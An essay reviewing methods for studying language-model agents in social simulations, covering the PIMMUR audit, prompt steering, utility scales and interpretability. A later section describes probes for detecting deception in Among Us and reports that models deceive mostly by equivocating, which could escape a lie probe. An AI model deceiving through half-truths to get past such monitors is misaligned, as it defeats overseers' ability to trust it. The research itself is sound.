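Many researchers try to learn about people by simulating groups of voters, gossips or social media users with language-model agents, hoping that the simulated group will behave as a human one would. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 576 such simulations from 350 papers and found that only 2.4 per cent met all six of its criteria for a valid study. It also reran five simulations after changing the suspect parts of the design. The reported effect shrank in four and remained in the fifth.

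### Demand characteristics

The review takes up an old problem in experiments on people. Around 1960, the psychiatrist Martin Orne looked for a task so pointless that volunteers would refuse to continue. He gave them about 2,000 sheets of additions, and they were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours.

Orne used the term demand characteristics for the cues that tell participants what an experimenter hopes to see. In a study of hypnosis, he taught one group of students an invented claim that hypnosis makes the dominant hand go rigid. When he later hypnotised them, several developed a rigid dominant hand, while students who hadn't heard the claim did not. A researcher who didn't know what the first group had been taught might have mistaken the rigidity for an effect of hypnosis itself.

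A prompt can influence a language model in both ways. It can tell the model outright how to behave, and models are at least as obedient as Orne's volunteers. It can also describe a set-up so famous that the model knows the expected result, as the hypnotised students did. Experimental economists try to minimise these effects when they study people, and *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same principle to studies of models.

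### Six criteria

Zhou and colleagues named their criteria Profile, Interaction, Memory, Minimal-Control, Unawareness and Realism, which gives the acronym PIMMUR.

| Criterion | What a study must do | How the audit checked |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Give agents different characters or backgrounds | Looked for any assigned background, personality, values, thinking style or role |
| Interaction | Let agents respond to each other, not to figures the researcher supplies | Asked whether one agent's output affects another agent |
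| Memory | Let agents carry information between rounds | Required several rounds and some stored record |
| Minimal-Control | Avoid telling agents to show the behaviour under study | Six language models judged the prompts |
| Unawareness | Keep agents from working out which effect the researcher wants | Six language models tried to name it |
| Realism | Compare the results with evidence about people | Recorded what the study used for comparison |

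The search covered papers from December 2022 to May 2026 and found 2,575 records. Three language models screened these by majority vote. Two human reviewers screened a random sample of 100 and agreed with the models on 97.

To test Unawareness, Zhou and colleagues showed six frontier models the original instructions and asked them to name the social phenomenon under study. On average, the models identified it in 65.2 per cent of cases. The rate was 84 per cent for studies of conformity but only 25 per cent for open-ended agent societies and 8 per cent for crowd movement, though the last two categories have just ten studies each. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues suggest that a large environment with many possible actions hides what the researcher is looking for, which would explain the lower rates. If so, models are less likely to recognise what is being studied in a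 simulated town than in a two-player game. The town's prompt can still steer its residents, as Emergence AI's did when it listed punching a neighbour among the ways to gain influence.

For Minimal-Control, the six models judged that an average of 50.6 per cent of the prompts steered agents towards the result. The review includes 18 studies of hidden-role games, and the published percentages imply that 15 of them had usable prompts. On average, the judges found steering in 79 per cent of those 15. This is to be expected, because a werewolf's instructions have to include hiding its identity, which a judge looking for steering towards deception will count.

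Only eight studies concern emotion and relationships, a category that includes speed dating, marital crises and school bullying. About six had usable prompts. On average, the judges found steering in 28 per cent of these, but the models recognised the phenomenon in 72 per cent. Familiar scenarios may therefore be a bigger problem for the dating simulations than leading instructions. With only six studies, however, changing one verdict moves a judge's score by 17 percentage points.

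The figure of 2.4 per cent looks less damning once we consider how hard it is to pass six tests at once. Suppose a study has a two-in-three chance of meeting each of three criteria and an even chance of meeting each of the others. If the criteria are independent, it will meet all six with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{27},$$

or 3.7 per cent. Those were roughly the pass rates in a pilot review of 39 papers that Zhou and colleagues used to develop the criteria. Four of the 39 passed every test, including the 2023 study of Smallville, the simulated town that made this kind of research popular.

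### Fake news and confirmation bias

A study can break a criterion and still reach the right answer, so the reruns matter more than the count of studies that break one. Zhou and colleagues chose five studies to rerun that had published their code, drew conclusions about human behaviour, and broke either Minimal-Control or Unawareness. These reruns can show that breaking a criterion sometimes changes a result, but not how often it does so among the other 571 studies.

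In the fake news simulation, the program gave a story to two of 30 GPT-3.5 agents, and the agents then discussed it for 20 rounds. The original prompt said that people often show confirmation bias and that the agent "should demonstrate a similar tendency" by trusting information that fits its existing beliefs. With this instruction, 56 per cent of agents believed the story at the end, compared with 33 per cent without it.

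This is the cleanest of the five comparisons because the two versions differed by a single instruction. It shows that much of what the original study reported as a social process was agents obeying that instruction. Agents given the instruction repeated it word for word when explaining why they believed the story.

The story started with two of the 30 agents, or 7 per cent, and still reached a third of them, so Zhou and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that the spread of belief "largely collapsed". Results also differed between stories, which the average does not show. Without the instruction, agents used basic geography to reject a claim about hurricanes at the equator, and in nearly all runs with scientific misinformation of this kind, no agent believed it by the end of five rounds.

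The printed statistics contain a slip. The paper gives a t-value of 4.35 with 17 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.011, but such a t-value would give a p-value below 0.001. The 0.011 fits the unpaired test described in the paper's methods. If the printed spreads of 32.16 and 18.17 points are standard deviations across 18 runs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{32.16^2 + 18.17^2}{18}} \approx 8.7$$

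points, and the difference of 23.3 points gives a t-value of about 2.7. The result is significant under either test.

### Friends, enemies and Heider's theory

The second rerun concerned social balance theory, which goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider. It predicts that relationships among three people settle into stable patterns, such as three mutual friends, or two friends with a common enemy. The original study used three agents. Each read a prompt that gave its opinion of a second agent, the second agent's opinion of the third, and its own opinion of the third. The prompt ended with a question about whether its new opinion of the second agent would be negative or positive.

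Zhou and colleagues ran this with Llama 3 70B ten times from each of the 64 possible starting positions, and 61 per cent of the groups ended up balanced. They then gave the agents names and personalities, stopped telling them who liked whom, and had them talk to one another. Each agent described its opinions in its own words, and a program scored the descriptions as positive or negative. Only 34 per cent of these groups ended up balanced.

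The original result probably arose partly because the agents recognized the experiment's purpose. When the purpose was obvious, they often cited Heider's theory while deciding how to treat the others. In the new version, an agent with two friends who disliked each other typically remarked on the awkwardness and stayed friends with both.

But the redesign changed more than the model's awareness of the theory. An agent that doesn't know its two friends are enemies has no reason to choose between them, even if it would choose if it knew. The new scoring method could also have changed the result, because a polite description of someone the agent dislikes may count as positive. The drop from 61 to 34 per cent is therefore weak support for the paper's claim that models produce balance only when the prompt supplies a theoretical template.

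Zhou and colleagues also used this simulation to test individual criteria. Enforcing Interaction had almost no effect on the share of balanced groups, while adding different profiles lowered it by 14 points and enforcing Unawareness lowered it by 26. The paper calls these variants "incremental", which may mean that each change was added to the previous ones. If so, the 26 points are the combined effect of all three changes, and Unawareness contributed only about 12. If the changes were tested separately, Unawareness alone lowered the share by 26 points. Enforcing Unawareness here also included withholding the facts about who likes whom, and the test covers three of the six criteria in one of the five reruns.

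### Telephone, herding and network growth

In the telephone game, 15 agents pass a message along a chain. The original prompt told each agent to retell the message in its own words "as accurately as possible". Zhou and colleagues removed that last phrase and ran 100 chains with each version of the prompt, using GPT-3.5. Without the phrase, the message's similarity in meaning to the original fell by an extra 0.011 per step, or about 0.15 over the whole chain.

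They describe the shorter prompt as revealing the model's natural tendency to distort messages, but that prompt still asks for a retelling "in your own words", which invites changes. A prompt that asked the agent only to pass the message on might have produced exact copies. Removing one instruction shows only the effect of that instruction, because the model is still following others.

A third version told agents to be as *inaccurate* as possible. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between this version and the one without the accuracy phrase (estimate 0.044, p = 0.079). They treat the two as alike, but the result doesn't show that they are equal. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.005 to 0.093, so the true difference could be zero or twice the estimate. The estimate is also four times as large as the significant difference of 0.011, though it is much less precise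 and the two coefficients may not be on the same scale.

The herding study tested whether an agent would abandon its answer to a multiple-choice question after seeing what other agents had chosen. The original prompt listed those answers. Zhou and colleagues replaced the list with a conversation in which other agents argued for a particular answer. The tested agent, run on GPT-4o mini, had to work out what they thought. Across 2,152 questions, the odds of switching were 1.54 times as high with the list as with the conversation. For example, if 30 per cent of agents switched after a conversation, about 40 per cent would switch after reading the list.

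Herding therefore became weaker but didn't generally disappear. The redesign also introduced some steering, because its prompts told the other agents which answer to favour. A list of eight matching answers and a conversation differ in how recognisable they are, but the list also shows exactly how many others agree, which would influence a sensible person too.

The last rerun, on network growth, supported the original result. Agents joined a social network one at a time and chose whom to befriend. In the original version, each newcomer saw how many friends everyone had, and a few members ended up with very many links. Zhou and colleagues hid those numbers. Each newcomer talked to every existing member, wrote a one-sentence impression of each, and chose friends from the impressions. They used 300 agents instead of the original 2,500 because this method takes about 45,000 conversations for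 300 agents and more than three million for 2,500.

Even without the most obvious cue, the new network also had a few very popular members. In both versions, the number of agents with $k$ links was compatible with a power law, falling in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$. The estimated exponent was 1.90 in the original design and 2.13 in the new one. At 2.13, there are about 4.4 times as many agents with ten links as with 20. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the exponents runs from −0.37 to 0.84, so the two networks could still differ considerably in how unequally links are distributed.

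### Was it only the wording?

Any change to a prompt can alter a model's behaviour, so the reruns might have differed from the originals only because the wording changed. Zhou and colleagues checked this by paraphrasing the prompts in two of the five simulations, changing about as many words as their redesigns had. In the fake news simulation, removing the instruction to show bias still reduced the number of believers, but by 16 points instead of 23. The effect is therefore not specific to one wording, though its size may depend on the wording.

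In the network simulation, the paraphrase raised the original design's exponent from 1.90 to 2.14, a slightly larger change than the redesign had made. This is another reason to treat the two designs' exponents as indistinguishable.

The check covers only part of what can go wrong. Ye and colleagues distinguish changes to a simulation's design from changes in how the prompt presents that design, such as changes in layout. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, changing only the persona's layout shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by more than 70 points. A paraphrase that replaces words but keeps the paragraphs would not reveal such an effect.

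### Models as judges

The recognition and steering rates both rely on language models as judges. To check the steering verdicts, Zhou and colleagues compared them with human verdicts on 33 simulations and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. This statistic corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of cases where they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

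$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The models' decisions about which papers belonged in the review matched people's 97 per cent of the time. Chance would have produced 67.3 per cent agreement, so kappa was (97 − 67.3)/(100 − 67.3), or 0.91.

On steering, kappa averaged only 0.49, ranging from 0.24 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.61 for Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.49 means that a model's verdict matches the human one on about 75 per cent of the 33 prompts and differs on about eight.

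The judges also disagreed with each other. GPT-5.6 found steering in 72 per cent of all prompts and Gemini in 27 per cent. For hidden-role games, GPT-5.6 flagged all 15 prompts and Gemini flagged eight. The average of 50.6 per cent depends heavily on the choice of judges, and a different panel could easily have produced a figure of a third or two-thirds.

People were generally more lenient than the models, which often flagged ordinary personality descriptions as steering even though their instructions explicitly allowed such descriptions. The audit also counted a three-to-three tie among its six judges as a violation of the criterion. Both practices would lower the number of studies that passed.

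Missing information could instead inflate the pass rates. Zhou and colleagues left out cases where a paper didn't disclose enough to judge, and they argue that authors who don't publish their prompts are more likely to have broken a rule. They therefore regard their pass rates as upper limits. That may be right for the criteria they could check mechanically, such as Memory, but the judges' strictness could outweigh the effect of missing information on the pass rate for steering.

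They acknowledge that the best test would be to remove the suspect sentence and run the simulation again, but this wasn't feasible for 576 studies. The fake news rerun is more convincing than any number of verdicts on prompts because it used that test.

### Does recognition change what a model does?

A more basic weakness of the recognition test is that it gave the models a hint that agents don't get during a simulation. It told them to forget their previous instructions, asked whether those instructions replicated a social experiment, and asked them to name the phenomenon "that the user is studying on you". A model that names the theory when asked may not identify it during a simulation. The same problem affects the questions Barrie and Törnberg asked about the naming game.

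Most of the original studies also used different models from those that took the test. A frontier model from 2026 may recognise a set-up that GPT-3.5 would not have recognised in 2023. The paper that reported the simulation may even be in its training data. The 65.2 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to the risk for new studies than to what went wrong in old ones.

An agent may recognise the experiment without acting any differently. Flint Ashery and colleagues defended the naming game by arguing that a model can recognise a game and still take its prompt literally. To test whether recognition affects behaviour, an experimenter has to vary recognition and see whether behaviour changes.

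Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, did something similar with several classic experiments, including the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. Asch's participants said which of three lines matched a reference line after several other people, secretly working with the experimenter, had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of participants' answers followed the group. Bose gave models a text version in which five scripted peers answered wrongly first. The system prompt described this as a routine group task in one condition and as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment in another.

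Naming the experiment in the prompt greatly changed the behaviour of one of the three models but had little or no effect on the other two. None of them went along with the group when the prompt did not name the experiment. When it did, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B gave the wrong answer in 83 per cent of trials. It often stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer instead. The two Llama models stayed below 1 per cent.

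In the unnamed condition, none of Bose's models acted out the famous result, even though the task was the textbook version of one of the best-known experiments in psychology. Zhou and colleagues found that frontier models recognise most conformity studies from their prompts, but they tested different models. We therefore can't tell whether Bose's models failed to recognise the experiment without its name or recognised it and answered correctly anyway.

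Bose also replaced the lines with invented symbols. With the experiment still named, this change reduced gpt-oss-120B's conformity from 83 to 39 per cent of trials. When the prompt also described Llama 3.3 70B as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony, the model conformed in 46 per cent of trials with lines and 4 per cent with symbols, which suggests that it was recalling the particular experiment.

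Other effects followed different patterns in gpt-oss-120B. People tend to prefer a sure outcome when the options are described as gains and a gamble when they are described as losses. The model showed this framing effect only when the prompt named it. The effect was stronger with invented scenarios than with the textbook one, so the model wasn't just repeating a published figure. Naming anchoring, the tendency to base an estimate on an arbitrary number, made almost no difference. The model ignored the number when it could already answer the question and copied it when the quantity was invented. The sunk cost effect, in which people continue a failing project because they have already paid for it, hardly appeared under any condition.

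However, the name of an experiment is a strong hint, and a model told that it is in a study of conformity may treat the word as an instruction to conform. Bose suggests testing this with a wrong label, such as describing the line task as a study of anchoring, but hasn't yet done so. Bose also used single models with scripted peers, so the results don't show how recognition would spread through a group of agents that react to one another.

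Zhou and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by using models trained only on old text. Talkie-13B, for example, is a model "from 1930", so its training text should predate Heider's balance theory and Asch's line-judgment experiments. If groups of such agents still formed balanced friendships, recall of the theory couldn't be the reason.

### Claims about people and claims about models

Zhou and colleagues limit their criteria to studies that use models to learn about human behaviour. They write that the criteria don't apply to studies that ask whether a particular group of machines behaves in a certain way. Many of the experiments on dating, bargaining and voting agents make claims about the machines themselves, so failing the audit wouldn't necessarily count against them.

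In the pilot review, the naming game failed Profile because its agents were identical, Realism because it wasn't validated against human data, and Unawareness because models could identify the game. The first two are serious faults in a simulation of people, but they aren't faults in a study of which letter a group of Llama agents will settle on.

A result that is wrong about people can still tell us something about models. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions. Bose tried to reproduce this by asking a model for its preference many times and having it estimate how many others would agree. Every "participant" was the same model, so nearly all of them agreed, but the estimates stayed close to a modest majority. The model therefore appeared to underestimate agreement by 4 to 19 points, the reverse of the human pattern. Bose rightly calls this a measurement artefact,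 but it is useful to anyone who plans to run a hundred copies of one model together, because it shows that the copies are more alike than the model predicts.

Whether differences between models count as error also depends on the research question. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) gave models a survey experiment on how accurate people judge information to be, and compared their answers with those of human participants. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the size of the effects varied between models. A researcher who wants to predict human answers has to treat this variation as error, while a researcher comparing models would report it as the result.

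Claims about people also require more than a matching average. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) argues that simulated participants should preserve the relationships a researcher would estimate from human participants, including how an effect varies between kinds of people. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 10 points among both young and old people, but the simulation shows a 20-point rise among the young and none among the old. If the two groups are the same size, the averages match, but a campaign that relied on the simulation would ignore the old, who are half of the people it could persuade.

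*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) raises an objection that redesigning the prompt could not answer. It accepts that groups of language models produce emergent patterns, but argues that cooperation and punishment are interesting in people because each person could do better by acting against the group. Language-model agents, it argues, have nothing to gain or lose, so they face no such conflict. By contrast, it describes the agents in Thomas Schelling's model of segregation as crude but "interested".

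Schelling's agents, though, had only a rule that made them move when too few neighbours resembled them. If having such a rule counts as having an interest, the small model that He and colleagues retrained to win hidden-role games seems to have one too. The objection is stronger against an agent that has not been trained to win and only reads about points in its prompt. Even then, it undermines conclusions about human conflict more than conclusions about the agent, since companies may well deploy agents that pursue whatever goal their instructions describe.

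Researchers who study models for their own sake still need controls. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), which treats groups of agents as worth investigating in their own right, requires a result to hold when incidental details of the implementation change. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) recommends changing the suspected cause of a pattern and checking whether the effect is stable across models and wordings. The fake news rerun did this for one model and two wordings.

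Minimal-Control is the most important of the six criteria for claims about models, and it should be stricter for those claims than it was in the audit. Human reviewers accepted assigned personalities because real people have personalities and a simulated population needs some variety. But if the claim is that a *model* is aggressive or loyal, a personality written by the designer is a competing explanation. The audit's standard made it an error for judges to flag prompts with assigned personalities, but many of those flags would be correct under the stricter standard.

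A model that recognizes a famous experiment by name and always gives the famous answer has a stable and fairly predictable habit. gpt-oss-120B seems to have this habit with Asch's experiment. But it would be a mistake to call the habit conformity and expect it in an ordinary meeting, where nobody mentions Asch. In Bose's trials that didn't name the experiment, the same model ignored the group every time.

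## What models say about their preferences, and what is found inside them

Asking a model about its preferences takes much less work than watching it play a thousand games, and many simulations end with the agents being asked to explain their behavior. Asking would be a good substitute for watching if the answers predicted what the model does. Researchers have compared models' answers with their behavior, and have also looked for preferences in models' internal activity.

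### Questionnaires and behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 post-trained models two personality questionnaires, one on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and one on self-regulation. The same models then did tasks adapted from psychology. In one, they decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with good cards earning points and bad ones losing them. Other tasks measured stereotyping, honesty about their own confidence, and sycophancy, which here meant changing an answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. Each model did everything 27 times, with three runs for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

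Psychologists know roughly which traits go with which behaviour in people. Agreeable people, for example, tend to go along with others. In the models, only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Chance alone would make about 5 per cent significant, so the questionnaires did contain some information about behaviour. But just 52 per cent of the significant links ran in the direction found in people, so anyone who interpreted a model's answers as they would a person's would have been wrong about the direction nearly half the time.

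Post-training made the answers more consistent than those of the base models on five of the six traits. A model can therefore describe itself the same way under many prompts without acting accordingly, in which case only its way of answering questionnaires is stable.

The weak result may come partly from the design. For the results on individual models, Han and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same model. If a model's self-description hardly varies between runs, there is little variation to compare with its behaviour. This doesn't tell us whether a model that calls itself cautious takes fewer risks than one that calls itself bold. The largest models, all of them now old, also did better. For Qwen3-235B, 82 per cent of the links between self-description and behaviour ran in the same direction as in humans, compared with 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet,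 though only Qwen's figure was clearly above chance.

Han and colleagues also gave the model personas made of words that describe an agreeable or a self-controlled person, then tested whether they could detect the persona from the model's answers. In one example, each standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the agreeable persona was present by about 52 ($e^{3.95}$), while each standard deviation of sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03 ($e^{0.03}$). The persona changed how the model described itself but had little effect on how often it gave in. Across three ways of writing the persona, the effect on sycophancy was sometimes statistically significant but always small.

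The type of instruction may explain why this result differs from the repeated games. Willis and colleagues shifted cooperation by about 60 points by asking for a selfish player instead of a collective one, an instruction directly about the choice in the game. A list of adjectives such as "kind" and "trusting" leaves the model to work out what they imply for a moral dilemma, and it may not do so.

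### Interviews after a simulation

An interview after a simulation is a questionnaire with a longer prompt, so the same doubts apply. If the persona is still in the prompt, the model can fluently describe the character's motives whether or not they affected its choices. For example, one character in *ANIMASK* kept saying in interviews that she was ruthless, but she did not act that way in the story.

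A model's explanation of its earlier choice also depends on what the program shows it. If an interviewer gives the model only a summary of the game, it has no better evidence about that choice than any other reader of the summary. It will probably offer the reason that best fits the story, as the contestants on NetMind's dating show may have done.

Researchers can still use interviews to form hypotheses. If the agent playing Nora says it chose Daniel because he keeps his arrangements, a researcher can rerun the round with Felix as the reliable one. The agent's choice in the rerun, rather than its explanation, is the evidence.

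### Turning choices into a scale

Another approach is to ask a model for many small choices instead of one self-description. Suppose it must choose between Daniel, Felix and a third candidate, Omar, two at a time. If it picks Daniel over Felix, Felix over Omar and Daniel over Omar, we can describe its choices by giving Daniel 3 points, Felix 2 and Omar 1. A set of numbers like this is called a utility scale.

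If the model instead picked Omar over Daniel but made the other two choices as before, Daniel would need more points than Felix, Felix more than Omar, and Omar more than Daniel. That is impossible, and such choices are called circular. Two of the eight possible patterns of choice across three pairs are circular, so a model that chose between each pair with equal probability would make circular choices 25 per cent of the time.

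Real models don't always give the same answer, so Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, treated the utility of each option as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose every variance is 0.5, so the denominator is 1. If the model picks Daniel over Felix 76 per cent of the time, their means are 0.7 apart. If it picks Felix over Omar 62 per cent of the time, theirs are 0.3 apart. The scale then predicts that it will pick Daniel over Omar $\Phi(1.0)$ of the time, or 84 per cent. If the model actually does so 40 per cent of the time, a single scale doesn't describe its choices.

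Mazeika and colleagues used this method on 23 models and 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They described two outcomes to the model, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples were circular. The scale predicted new choices better in larger models. When the questions were open-ended, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time.

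Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models. The models' choices are consistent, but a very simple rule can also produce consistent choices. If a program always picked the outcome with the shorter description, its choices would never be circular, provided the lengths differed. The models also chose between descriptions, and their choices had no consequences, so these are stated preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge.

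Their study also shows that the method works on assigned characters. They told Llama 3.3 70B that it was one or another American politician and fitted a scale to each. The scales for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. If one model can produce different scales for different politicians, the scale it produces without a persona may belong to its default character. That character may be very stable, but a well-fitting scale doesn't show how stable it is.

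### Adding a neutral answer

The best-known result in *Utility Engineering* is an estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues asked the model to compare different numbers of lives in different countries, fitted a curve for each country with the utility of $N$ lives equal to $a \ln N + b$, and calculated the ratio from these curves.

A ratio like this can come from a small preference. If $a$ is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is

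$$N = e^{(b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}})/a}$$

If the gap between the two values of $b$ is 0.46, one Japanese life is worth about 1.6 American lives when $a$ is 1 and about ten when $a$ is 0.2. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives will therefore have extreme exchange rates even if it hardly distinguishes between countries.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it again ranked some countries' lives above others'. When given a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair. They conclude that the ranking came largely from how the question was asked.

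The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o has no leaning, since a model that has learned to avoid ranking people would also give them. A forced choice may reveal a slight leaning that wouldn't show if the model could answer neutrally. Which result is more useful depends on whether the situation we want to predict has a neutral option. NetMind's finale had none, but agents in Li's simulated dating app could reject everyone, so a choice there is better evidence that the agent liked the person.

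The order of the options can also affect which outcome a model chooses. When a choice was close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when they have to choose. If only one order had been tested, this habit would have looked like a preference for one of the outcomes. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into an even split, and scales that used the averages predicted new choices better.

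### Do the preferences survive a change of wording?

The two studies seem to disagree here. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the questions after long passages about software. The resulting scales for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still correlated strongly with the originals.

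Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of the answer's text. These changes often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also had models judge pairs of cover letters that expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Requiring a reason before the rating significantly changed the results for three of the six pairs of values. Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also significantly changed the results for three, and varying the rating scale between four, five and six points changed them for five.

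Both sets of results can be right. Mazeika and colleagues changed the wording but always required a choice between two options, while Khan and colleagues changed the form of the answer. Some of the 500 outcomes were also far better than others. If a model always prefers a kayak to an asteroid impact, its scales will correlate highly across wordings even if the outcomes in the middle change order. Survey answers and cover letters involve finer distinctions, which change more easily.

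More recent evidence fits this explanation. In Marks and colleagues' coin-flip experiment, the preference persisted across many rewordings, but the model was choosing between a task it favours and a harmful one. Contestants on a dating show are much more alike, so we should expect a model's ranking of them to depend more on the wording.

### Probes and steering

Researchers who can see inside a model don't have to rely on its answers. At each of its layers, a model represents every token as a list of numbers, which we can call $h$. A probe is a classifier that reads this internal activity. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

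$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

Researchers find the weights by recording the model's activity on many labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and choosing the weights that best separate the labelled groups. They then test the probe on new examples.

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an outcome's place on the utility scale from the model's internal activations as it processed that outcome alone. The probes worked better in larger models, where they were nearly as accurate as the scale itself. The information needed to rank an outcome is therefore present before the model compares it with another.

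But a probe shows only a correlation. Suppose a probe detects from the model's activity that Felix has broken two arrangements, and the model usually rejects Felix. The model may be rejecting him only because he is listed second, in which case the information about broken arrangements has no effect on its choice.

Steering tests this by altering the activity and observing how the model's behavior changes. The researcher picks a direction $v$, such as one associated with unreliability, and replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If the model starts rejecting Daniel when the researcher adds the unreliability direction at the tokens that describe him, its choice depends on that part of its activity. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, although a large enough change may push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

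### Detecting lies in Among Us

Among Us is a hidden-role game. Most players are Crewmates, who complete simple tasks, while a few are Impostors, who try to eliminate the Crewmates without being caught (*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). The players periodically meet to discuss their suspicions and vote someone out.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used linear probes and sparse autoencoders to detect deception from models' internal activity in a text version of the game, according to *Lies We Can See* (2026), a study of the same game in a three-dimensional world. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once.

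In this game, it is hard to tell whether a probe detects lies or only the speaker's role. Suppose Impostors make 100 statements, 80 of them false, and Crewmates make 100, two of them false. A probe that responds only to the word "Impostor" in the prompt would label every Impostor statement a lie and every Crewmate statement true. It would be right about 178 of the 200 statements, or 89 per cent, without using any information about whether each statement was true.

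*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for deception and sabotage, provides data that can separate the two. It sorts 6,464 statements by the speaker's role and by whether the statement is false given what the speaker knows. If all four combinations are equally common, the probe in the example above will be right only half the time. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers replayed their turns with an instruction to assert a particular falsehood, which produced 1,616 false statements, a quarter of the total. A lie told on request may differ internally from a spontaneous one, so a probe that detects the first kind might not detect the second.

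The data also leave out statements that mislead without asserting anything false. These may matter most, because models playing Among Us deceive mostly by equivocating and seldom tell outright lies, according to a study by Milkowski and Weninger (2026) cited in *Lies We Can See*. The Qwen model that He and colleagues retrained also moved from falsehoods towards evasions and half-truths. A probe that catches every false statement could therefore miss much of the deception.

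A probe can help to distinguish a lie from a mistake, which a transcript often can't. But even a perfect lie detector would not show that a model is inclined to deceive, since a model playing an Impostor may be lying only because the role requires it.

### Emotion concepts and preferences

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, goes further by using steering to change Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, in which a character experienced that emotion, and recorded the model's internal activity as it processed them. They averaged the activity for each emotion, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. This left one direction in the model's activity for each emotion, which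 they could use both to probe the model and to steer it.

The probes respond to meaning as well as to particular words. In one example, a user mentioned taking a dose of a painkiller. The readings changed as the researchers raised the dose from a safe to a dangerous level and kept the rest of the sentence the same.

Sofroniew and colleagues then measured the model's preferences among 64 activities. They asked it to choose between each pair of activities in both orders (4,032 questions) and converted the choices into Elo ratings like those in the hidden-role tournaments. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

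The model tended to prefer an activity more if it strongly activated the "blissful" direction (correlation 0.71) and less if it strongly activated "hostile" (−0.74). If all 171 probes were unrelated to the model's preferences, the strongest correlation across 64 activities would reach only about 0.35 by chance. But these correlations don't show that the model uses the emotion concepts to choose. A description of fraud might activate "hostile" because fraud is a hostile act, while the model rejects it for some other reason.

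The steering experiment divided the activities into two halves and added an emotion direction to the model's activations only while it read the activities in one half. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. If the model had previously been evenly divided between one of these activities and an alternative whose rating stayed the same, it would choose the activity 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile" added.

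They repeated this with 35 emotions. Those with the strongest correlations in the first experiment also tended to have the largest effects when added (a correlation of 0.85). Random disruption would not produce this pattern, so steering probably did not merely confuse the model. However, the changes were large, at about half the typical size of the model's activity. The experiment therefore shows that emotion concepts can affect the model's preferences, but it is weaker evidence of how much they do so in an ordinary conversation.

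### A character's feelings or the model's?

The emotion directions came from stories about invented characters. The model needs to represent anger to predict what an angry character will say, and it uses the same representations when a user is upset or when it writes its own replies. Sofroniew and colleagues found that these directions track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text. They found no persistent internal state that belonged to the Assistant, although the model can track its emotions by using earlier parts of the text.

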